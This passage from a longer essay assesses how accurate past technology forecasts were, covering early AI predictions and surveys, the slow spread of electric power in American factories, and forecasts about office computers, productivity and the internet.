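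This strictness would lower Arb's scores too, but it does not explain the whole gap, because the two projects graded different people. Luu's futurists mostly predicted sweeping change. Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would not be too exciting. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the bets in Luu's account, mostly by betting against dramatic claims. A hit rate therefore depends on which questions a forecaster chooses as well as how well they answer them.

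Luu found that people with deep knowledge of a narrow field made better predictions. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions about the software industry, mostly for the next five to ten years. Yegge scored 50% on the strict rule and between 78% and 89% when Luu gave credit for getting the direction right. Luu attributes this accuracy to knowledge of the field, but admits picking the accurate forecasters from memory, which could bias the sample. Wise, however, found little difference in accuracy between one forecaster and another, expert or not.

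### Which misses were early

None of these scores measures how early or late the predictions were. Arb's spreadsheet for Clarke records when he made each prediction and the target year, but not when the event happened. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally used the writer's average horizon. In 1960 Clarke wrote that surgeons would one day operate "a world away from their patients", with every hospital able to call on the best specialists. He gave no date, so Arb assigned the prediction to 1997 and marked it wrong. In 2001, four years after the assigned date, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, but the routine service Clarke described still does not exist.

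Kahn and Wiener's list gives better evidence about speed because it had a deadline. An innovation that arrived early still counted as a hit, so every genuine miss either came late or never came. If Kahn and Wiener gave each item even odds, 45 hits would be no sign of a speed bias. If they expected 90 to 95 hits, about half the list failed to arrive when they thought it would. Even on the milder reading, they expected at least 14 more hits than Albright's judges found. Karnofsky thinks past forecasters were mainly overconfident, rather than unable to make interesting predictions with a fair chance of being right. That is a fair defence of their imagination, but forecasters who are overconfident that innovations will arrive by a deadline are still overestimating how fast they will come.

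Some of the forecasts that came true may also have done so later than expected. Kahn and Wiener thought most of the innovations would come "long before" 2000, and satellite television did not become a mass business in Britain or the United States until around 1990. But the innovations they left out, such as the personal computer, came sooner than the book led readers to expect.

According to Luu, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original date, though only 15 years had passed. Luu attributes the error partly to Kurzweil rounding up the current gain to almost half a year per year, when it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

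Fye (2013) pooled many forecasts and found that they were as likely to put events too late as too early. But a timing comparison needs an actual date, so it can't include forecasts of things that have not happened, such as human hibernation.

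## Early predictions about artificial intelligence, 1957 to 2012

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate for computers, but the specialists trying to make computers think were much less accurate about their own field. Their most famous forecasts come from a speech Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, who worked at Carnegie and RAND. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years.

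Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had some evidence for their predictions. With J.C. Shaw, they had written a program that proved theorems in logic. Other programs played a fair game of checkers or basic chess, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois had composed music. Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful examples.

### Simon and Newell's four forecasts

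| Forecast for 1967 | Event that could count | Wait in years | Wait divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 19 | 1.9 |
| | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 39 | 3.9 |
| | Local smoothing conjecture, 2026 | 69 | 6.9 |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | A program's imitation of Bach fools an audience, 1997 | 40 | 4.0 |
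| Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | None so far | over 69 | over 6.9 |

Simon and Newell's chess prediction is the easiest to score. They added the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition", and the world title has stayed closed to machines, so the natural event to use is the six-game match in May 1997 in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion. That win came 29.5 years after their deadline, making the wait about four times as long as they forecast. In 1974, seven years after the deadline, an article in IEEE Spectrum still listed a class B chess program, roughly the standard of a club player, among the field's achievements.

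It is much harder to date when the prediction about the theorem came true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. But they had devised the argument themselves, so the computer neither discovered nor proved the theorem alone. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s that human mathematicians had failed to settle. That was a real machine proof, but the result mattered mainly to specialists. A reader who also requires the theorem to be important would have to choose a later result, such as the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in analysis, by OpenAI's models in October 2026. People had posed all three problems, so a very strict reader could reject even the last one because the machine should think up the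 theorem too. Scorers who agree on all these facts can therefore still choose dates fifty years apart, and even the earliest, 1976, is nine years late.

Whether the music forecast came true depends on taste. Simon reported in 1957 that a competent judge had found ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so on a generous reading the forecast was nearly true when he made it. A stronger candidate is a program by the composer David Cope that recombined patterns from a given composer's works. At a 1997 concert in Oregon, listeners heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by a music professor and an imitation by Cope's program, and took the program's piece for the real Bach. It is uncertain whether the forecast came true in 1997, because the listeners were not a panel of critics.

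Of the four forecasts, only the one about psychology depended mainly on what a profession would choose to do. Some psychologists write computer models, but most psychological theories are still verbal or statistical. Every psychology department has long been able to afford computers, yet most psychologists still preferred to work in other ways. This outcome fits Greenstein's account of speed bias, though one case is weak evidence.

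One explanation for the errors, from Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), is that people with the most imagination and expertise get so excited by a field's advances that they understate its difficulties. In chess, a program that knew the rules was still very far from playing like a champion, and closing much of that gap required vastly faster computers.

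### Predictions of general intelligence

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this prediction to 1965, when it appeared in a book of Simon's essays, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines were still far from that capability at either date.

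Simon's prediction is less sweeping in context. Simon, an economist as well as a computer scientist, expected comparative advantage to decide which work went to machines and which to people. Even if machines could do every job, employers would use them where their lead over people was greatest and keep people where it was smallest. He thought people would keep some manual work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. He also expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

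Simon made a very bold forecast about what machines would be able to do and, in the same passage, a mild one about their impact. People who quote only the first make it sound like a prediction of a world without work. The second held up better, since people still drove diggers and served customers in 1980, but this was because the machines that were supposed to be able to do everything had not arrived, not because of comparative advantage.

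Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. Minsky was 33 and lived until 2016. This would not count as a forecast under Mullins's rules, because Minsky said "may". In 1967 he wrote more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline passed in the 1990s and the forecast was wrong.

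Minsky probably never made the prediction for which he is most often quoted. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. The article also reported that other researchers said they would need 15 years. Minsky immediately denied making the prediction and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot as fit to roam the Moon when it could barely navigate a straight corridor. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of speed bias.

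In 1962 the statistician I.J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted wait had grown from 16 years to about 24.

A collection of famous early predictions about AI draws on people who published dates, so it leaves out most cautious observers. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one. Some cautious writers did publish their views. In 1960, Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and added that the wait might last another 10 years or 500. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 RAND report, which Muehlhauser expected to find weak but judged largely correct.

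### Two surveys from the early 1970s

Polls include people who would never have volunteered a prediction. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near artificial intelligence. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% 20 to 50 years, and 42% more than 50.

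Simon's prediction of twenty years was therefore a minority view by 1972. It may not have been one in 1960, before researchers had gone through a decade of disappointments. Very little is known about how the poll worked. According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, it is unclear even whether Michie ran it. Michie wrote that nobody had an objective basis for such predictions and that he could offer only samples of opinion.

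Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong, which hardly fits the field's reputation for absurd optimism. But the 50-year predictions were for 2022, and no computer matched an adult across the board by then, so about 59% of the respondents gave dates that were too early. The respondents who answered 20 years were off by at least 30 years, though those who answered 50 may have been off by only a little, depending on what one accepts as adult level.

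In the other survey, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) ran a Delphi study on a list of hypothetical products. They asked for two dates for each product, one for a prototype and one for a commercial version. This was an improvement on the RAND study, whose panels often gave one date for both.

The 41 experts answered three rounds of questions and expected the prototypes to appear between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. In a parallel workshop, members of an engineering society in San Francisco judged that all the products in the table below would probably be available within 15 years, or by about 1988. The two sets of answers leave a gap of roughly three to ten years between prototype and product.

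| Product | Expected prototype | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Police forces matched fingerprints by computer by the 1980s; phones recognised their owners' fingers and faces in the 2010s |
| Automatic medical diagnosis | About 1980 | A Stanford program, MYCIN, matched specialists in a 1979 test but never entered routine use; US regulators first authorised a system that diagnoses without a doctor in 2018 |
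| Factory robot with hand-eye coordination | About 1980 | General Motors had a camera-guided robot taking parts off a conveyor by about 1980 |
| Universal game player, up to master level | By 1980 | AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go in 2017 |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Dictation software for continuous speech reached ordinary buyers in 1997; speech recognition matched human transcribers in tests around 2017 |

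Prototypes that needed only narrow skills appeared roughly when predicted, but widespread use often came much more than ten years later. Fingerprint matching took about thirty years to spread from police computers to ordinary people's phones. The medical program MYCIN never came into general use, partly because nobody had settled who would be liable for its advice and partly because doctors had to type in each patient's details.

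Dictation, by contrast, went on sale before it met the experts' specification. Companies sold software that made many mistakes about twenty years before any system was as accurate as a human transcriber, so the gap between the survey's two dates was negative. Those dates were based on the assumption that a working prototype comes before a product, but customers will buy a poor version of something useful.

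Firschein and colleagues wrote in their 1974 article that they had been especially conscious of a tendency to overestimate the near future and underestimate the longer term. That is Amara's law, stated four years before the date that Futility Closet gives for Amara's own wording. The researchers had tried out their questionnaire on staff at Amara's institute. Although they were aware of this tendency, they gave dates for the typewriter and the game player that were more than thirty years too early.

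They also found that when respondents rated their own expertise, modest specialists marked themselves down and novices marked themselves up. Most ratings therefore clustered around "moderately expert," and the best-informed people lost the extra weight their answers were meant to get.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines with abilities comparable to a human's. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered the predictions for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

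Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. As a result, a poll of 67 people, such as Michie's, could count no more than one person's forecast. If someone forecast only partial AI or only superintelligence, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it.

The predicted dates for AI varied widely, and forecasters were often fifty years apart. They most often predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They rejected this idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five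 years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence, which is fair, since about two thirds of the predictions lay outside the range. But if forecasters always answer "about twenty years", a forecast made in year t of an event in year T has a timing error of T - t - 20, so the error is one year smaller for each year the forecaster waits. Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2030. A forecast of "twenty years" would be 50 years too early if made in 1960, 20 years too early if made in 1990, and exactly right if made in 2010, even though all three forecasters used the same rule and knew equally little. The average error of such a collection therefore depends heavily on when its forecasters were writing.

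Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because long-range forecasts had little chance of being in the failed group. A prediction made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date was less than 47 years away, and one made in 2005 only if its date was less than seven years away.

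Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I.J. Good and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two co-authors about what the data meant.

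Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | Share predicting 10 to 25 years | Share predicting over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but those trying to build general AI gave much earlier dates than AI researchers at large, who gave earlier dates than outsiders. Tichy found a similar pattern in Germany and Austria. Working on something may make people too hopeful about it, but the pattern may also arise because people who think general AI is a century away are unlikely to make a career of it.

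The collection also draws heavily on a few groups of people and a few periods. Muehlhauser examined a version that AI Impacts had edited, with 65 forecasts by individuals. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70% of the total. The people who compiled the list moved in some of the same circles, and might have found quite different forecasts if they had looked elsewhere, for example among machine-learning researchers.

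### What the dates leave out

Nearly all the forecasts in the collection are about what machines will be able to do, and they don't estimate how many firms will use a human-level machine or how soon.

The collection also has few forecasts from the 1980s, the one period before 2012 when businesses rushed to buy AI under that name. Companies took up expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task. The computer maker DEC was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986 with a program that configured customers' orders, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Firms then abandoned much of this technology at the end of the decade. The collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made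 between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computer power towards that of the brain.

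## Electric power in factories, 1880 to 1930

Electric power in American factories is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly. The economic historian Paul David made it famous with his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which used it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Devine (1983) traced its spread through factories in *From Shafts to Wires*. In 1889 American factories had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, roughly 0.3% of their capacity for driving machines. In 1899 the share was still under 5%, and by David's figures only 3% of American homes had electric light. Electricity passed half of factory capacity shortly before 1920, about 36 years after a factory first used it.

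The table sets these shares beside two measures of productivity in American manufacturing, rebased so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

For the first twenty years, electricity spread quickly while output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year and output per unit of capital fell. Then output per hour rose by 72% in a decade. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and fellow economic historian Gavin Wright estimate that manufacturing output relative to labour and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few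 exceptional firms cannot explain the surge.

If the ceiling is 100%, the shares from 1909 to 1929 fit a logistic curve with a growth rate of about 0.12 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 37 years.

### From one steam engine to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran between floors through holes that could also let fire spread. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and friction in the shafts used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory.

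Factory owners began by putting an electric motor where the engine had been. In 1891, steam was still usually cheaper than electricity for plants that needed a lot of power. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, used one motor to drive 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This let the mill draw power from a dam some distance away but changed nothing on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. A manager could shut down one department without stopping the others, and a typical plant burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%. The larger benefit was that architects could put departments in separate wings, where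 it would have been hard to run shafts from a central engine.

Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, removed the shafts altogether. Owners could then place machines in the order that work passed through the factory. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and the buildings became cleaner and better lit. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, which made light, single-storey plants practical. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and those who had done well were probably more likely to report them.

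Devine concludes that unit drive did not become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still found it hard to say in general whether group or unit drive was better. So when electricity passed the halfway mark, many of the motors counted were still turning shafts and belts.

The measure also exaggerates the later spread of electricity. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Suppose one factory has 100 horsepower of steam and another has 100 horsepower of group motors, so electricity's share is 50%. If the second factory changes to unit drive and installs 500 horsepower of motors, the share rises to 83%, although no more machines run on electricity than before.

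### Why owners waited

David and Wright treat electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and yields its full benefits only after further inventions and reorganisation. They attribute the slow uptake before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered mill spends 90 cents a yard on wages, cotton and coal. A new electric mill would have running costs of 75 cents a yard, plus 20 cents a yard for the building and machines, so the owner of the steam mill would lose 5 cents a yard by replacing it. Someone without a mill has to pay for a building either way, and would choose electricity if a new steam mill cost 110 cents a yard in all.

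Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used state reports on individual factories and found that the share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. New mills adopted it first. Of the 136 that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had bought an existing factory. Among older mills, those running on steam were more likely to convert than those running on water, which was cheap once the owner had paid for the wheel.

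Electricity also had to become cheap and available. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their electric motor capacity themselves, so a small firm often had to buy a power plant before it could use a motor. By 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57% of factory motor capacity. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission had cut the utilities' costs, and their rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17. Political changes also freed many utilities from regulation by individual towns, which allowed them to build regional networks.

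Other delays came from the machines. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines to connect directly to a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Utilities increasingly supplied alternating current, which suited cheap, simple motors, but the speed of those motors was hard to vary. This mattered less once factories bought more specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds.

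Many manufacturers did not know how to use motors well. In 1905 Detroit Edison, a utility, announced that it would lend them motors and do the engineering and installation free. The new factories also needed workers who could learn one routine after another, and employers took high-school attendance as a sign that someone could. The First World War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour.

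Britain shows how much these conditions affected the results. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. But the growth of manufacturing output relative to labour and capital rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to only 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright attribute part of the gap with the United States to American schooling and managers' experience with high wages, though Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency. A forecaster who correctly predicted the spread of motors in Britain could still have badly overestimated their effect on productivity.

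### Industries and places that electrified early

Later research suggests that some of the delay had little to do with reorganising factories. *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies* (Goldfarb, 2005) studied urban transit, printing and paper making, and dated when a workable electric solution became available for each. The long delays came before those dates, and adoption was generally rapid afterwards. Goldfarb contrasts this explanation with the common one that users found it costly to adapt. If Goldfarb is right, much of what looks like a single long adoption lag was time spent solving separate technical problems for each use. A forecaster in 1885 could have known that electric motors worked and still been wrong to assume they were ready for paper mills.

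*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. It measures how much faster productivity grew in energy-intensive industries than in others, and compares that gap between counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric station and counties further away. Near the stations, energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, being near a station was associated with about 10% faster productivity growth in an energy-intensive industry than in one with low energy needs.

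When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries regardless of location, they found the familiar long lag before gains appeared. They conclude that the gains came fast wherever cheap power was available but slowly in the country as a whole. This weakens the idea that factories everywhere needed decades to learn how to use electricity. Their finding does not fully contradict David, because they measured output per worker, which can rise just because each worker has more machinery. The surge of the 1920s was unusual because output per unit of capital also rose.

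Damron's evidence is more favorable to David's account. Cotton mills that ran entirely on electricity produced roughly 11% more per worker than mills without electricity, but mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. That is what one would expect if the benefits came from redesigning the whole factory. The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, such as differences in the mills' ages.

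The same data also suggest that motors alone did not cause the surge. When a mill electrified, its output relative to labour, machinery and power rose by about 9%. In American manufacturing as a whole, output relative to labour and capital rose by 76% in the 1920s. Cotton mills may have gained less than other factories, and Damron's figure comes from converted mills rather than plants designed around unit drive, but the difference is still very large. Studies that divide national growth among its causes, including David's, attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's gain to electrification, so changes in labour and management could also have contributed substantially.

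### What people at the time expected

Slow adoption is evidence of overestimation only if people expected it to be faster. Engineers argued about motors at length, but the ones Devine quotes rarely gave dates. In the 1890s most of them advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, except for the largest machines. By 1904 most observers correctly expected unit drive to take over eventually for nearly all large tools, but they did not say when.

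The engineer G. S. Dunn went further that year and said that individual motors would "soon be adopted for even very small machines". Under Mullins's rules for scoring forecasts, "soon" means within five years, or by 1909. Unit drive became the most common method of driving machinery only in the late 1910s and the 1920s, so Dunn was too early by about ten years or more. In the same discussion another engineer, F. B. Duncan, correctly identified an obstacle that Dunn's forecast left out. He warned that there would be no lasting progress until toolmakers redesigned their machines around the motor, and a textbook from 1928 still described this redesign as a trend.

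Engineers also misjudged the benefits. Salesmen promised savings of 20 to 60% on coal, and buyers then found larger savings that nobody had promised. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. Sellers underestimated the benefits, while the most enthusiastic engineers overestimated how quickly electric drive would spread. This pattern is closer to Amara's law than to a simple tendency to overestimate the speed of adoption.

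According to *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993), people at first valued electric drive less for its economics than for its promise to reverse the centralisation of industry and revive small businesses and craft shops. Utilities did bring power to many small manufacturers who had previously rented it from a landlord's shaft. But electricity also made very large plants easier to run, and in North Carolina the bigger cotton mills electrified sooner. The motors worked as their makers had promised, but the expected shift towards smaller, less centralised industry did not happen.

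Fiszbein and colleagues cite two studies, from 1929 and 1933, that noted that energy use in manufacturing had grown less than expected. Energy use is a poor guide to the spread of motors, though, because a factory that got rid of its shafts wasted less power.

Wise compared American predictions made from 1890 to 1940 with their outcomes and found that people predicted new technology better than its effects. By 1976, fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. That standard is generous, since any prediction still on its way was at least 35 years old. Expertise in the particular field was unrelated to accuracy, so electrical engineers probably had little advantage in predicting the future of electricity.

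Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. If Americans had greatly overestimated the pace of change, the predictions of no change should have been more accurate. However, Wise scored whether predictions came true, not how many years off they were, so the study could have missed a modest tendency to predict change too early.

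## Computers, the internet and mobile phones

Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Computers, the internet and mobile phones are a better test of forecasters than electric motors, because far more people put dates on what they expected.

### The office of 1995

In June 1975 George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, told BusinessWeek (1975) that there would be a revolution in the office within 20 years, and that in 1995 he would call up documents and read his mail on a screen on his desk. His staff had built the Alto, a desktop computer with a screen and a mouse, two years earlier, so he was predicting the spread of something he could already use.

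Pake's date was roughly right. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and about half did by the mid-1990s. A manager with a screen, stored documents and e-mail was not unusual in 1995.

People remember Pake better for a vaguer remark, that he did not know how much "hard copy" he would want in such a world. The futurist Alvin Toffler had gone further in 1970, calling paper copies "a primitive use of machines". But offices bought printers along with their computers, and staff found documents much easier to produce and revise. World consumption of office paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2000, and American Heritage's *The Myth of the Paperless Office* describes people as surrounded by more paper than ever. American office workers began to use less only after about 2001. Pake's remark was plainly wrong for 1995, the year he was describing, although The Death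 of the Copier's blog post *The Office of the Future* (2008) said he "got that right".

Other people in the 1970s expected slower change. BusinessWeek called the automated office a "gospel" that equipment makers and researchers were preaching. An executive at Lexitron, which sold word processors, said the biggest obstacle was the loyalty between a secretary and a single boss. The Economist's *The office of the future is coming in dribs and drabs* (1978) described a report by consultants who expected the integrated office to come slowly, even in America, partly because computers and fax machines could not yet exchange data. Pake was right about the screen on the desk, but connecting everything took a long time, as the consultants had expected.

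### Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1948 to 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while computers were spreading through offices.

*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on AI in American banks, lists four explanations that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson proposed in 1993 for why computers had not clearly raised productivity. Statisticians might be mismeasuring inputs and outputs, firms might need time to learn and adjust, computers might help one firm take profits from another without adding to the total, or managers might be spending money on computers badly. If firms only needed time, people who had expected computers to raise productivity were just early, but if computers mainly moved profits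 between rivals, the gains might never have come.

There were also too few computers to add much to economic growth. In the early 1990s computing equipment made up about 2% of American business capital. If it earned 1% of national income and the stock grew by 20% a year, it added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to see in figures that vary by more than that from year to year.

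After 1995 output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade. Part of the gain came from firms that made computers and chips, and part from heavy users of them, such as retailers and wholesalers. Reorganisation seems to have mattered, as it did in electrified factories. According to *The Innovation Tax*, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2000 that firms gained three to five times as much when they combined computers with decentralised decision-making as when they only bought the technology.

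The productivity boom ended in about 2004, and growth fell back to around 1.4% a year even though people were using computers more than ever. A prediction in 1975 that computers would transform productivity by 1985 was at least ten years early. Anyone who predicted in 2000 that the boom would last was also wrong.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offered an explanation for both the slump and the surge. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to train people, redesign its procedures and build know-how. Statisticians do not count most of this work as output, so at first the firm seems to be producing less with the same staff. Later the firm uses what it has built to produce more. Statisticians never counted those assets as inputs, so they credit the whole gain to productivity. On a chart, measured productivity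 dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's procedures around its new computers. Then the ten return to production, and all 100 workers together make $11 million of goods a year. The example ignores the cost of the computers to keep the sums simple.

| Period | Goods made per year | Uncounted investment per year | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
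|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | none | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9m | $1m | 90 | 100 |
| From year 3 | $11m | none | 110 | 106 |

In the last corrected figure, the $2 million spent on redesign counts as capital. If that capital costs 20% a year to own, the firm now makes $11 million of goods with inputs worth $10.4 million, a productivity gain of about 6%. A statistician who counts only goods and workers records a 10% fall followed by a 22% rise.

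Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) point out in a brief that the error disappears in the long run, even if firms keep making such investments. Once the investments and the capital they create grow at steady rates, the uncounted output and the uncounted input offset each other.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined, was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction was largest for software and smaller for computer hardware. The gap widened by about 4% between those dates, so the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after 2004. It also adds to growth before 2004, so it can't explain much of the slowdown in productivity growth since then.

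Their method uses stock-market values, on the reasoning that investors pay for a firm's hidden assets even when statisticians miss them. But investors also pay for market power, and sometimes for hype, so the estimates could be too high. Some more direct evidence comes from individual firms. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites Census Bureau data from 2025 in which most early adopters of industrial AI had disruptions at first and improvements later.

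Anyone who judges a forecast of a technology's impact against official productivity figures will therefore be too harsh in the early years and too generous later. The J-curve also gives enthusiasts an excuse, because they can call any disappointing figure the bottom of the J. Testing that claim requires evidence that firms are making large investments that the statistics leave out.

### The internet

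In the 1990s, some forecasters overestimated how quickly people would adopt the internet and others underestimated it. In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, writing in *Newsweek*, mocked the optimists' promises, including that people would buy books and newspapers online and that stores would become obsolete. He noted that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. Stoll was right that stores would survive but wrong about books, which Amazon began selling online that July.

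In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. It did not, and in 1997 he put the column in a blender and ate it in front of a conference audience. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He badly underestimated how much the internet would change the way people live and shop, but the productivity slowdown after 2004 makes his prediction less absurd as a forecast of economic output.

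Optimists made mistakes of similar size. In 1996 Nicholas Negroponte, head of the MIT Media Lab, was predicting a billion internet users by 2000. There were about 400 million that year, and the total passed a billion in 2005, so growth he expected to take four years took nine. Webvan, an online grocer, agreed in 1999 to pay about $1 billion for a chain of automated warehouses across the United States and went bankrupt two years later.

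The table uses surveys by the Pew Research Center and retail figures from the US Census Bureau.

| Year | American adults who used the internet | Online share of American retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 52% | about 1% |
| 2010 | about 76% | about 4.5% |
| 2024 | about 96% | about 16% |

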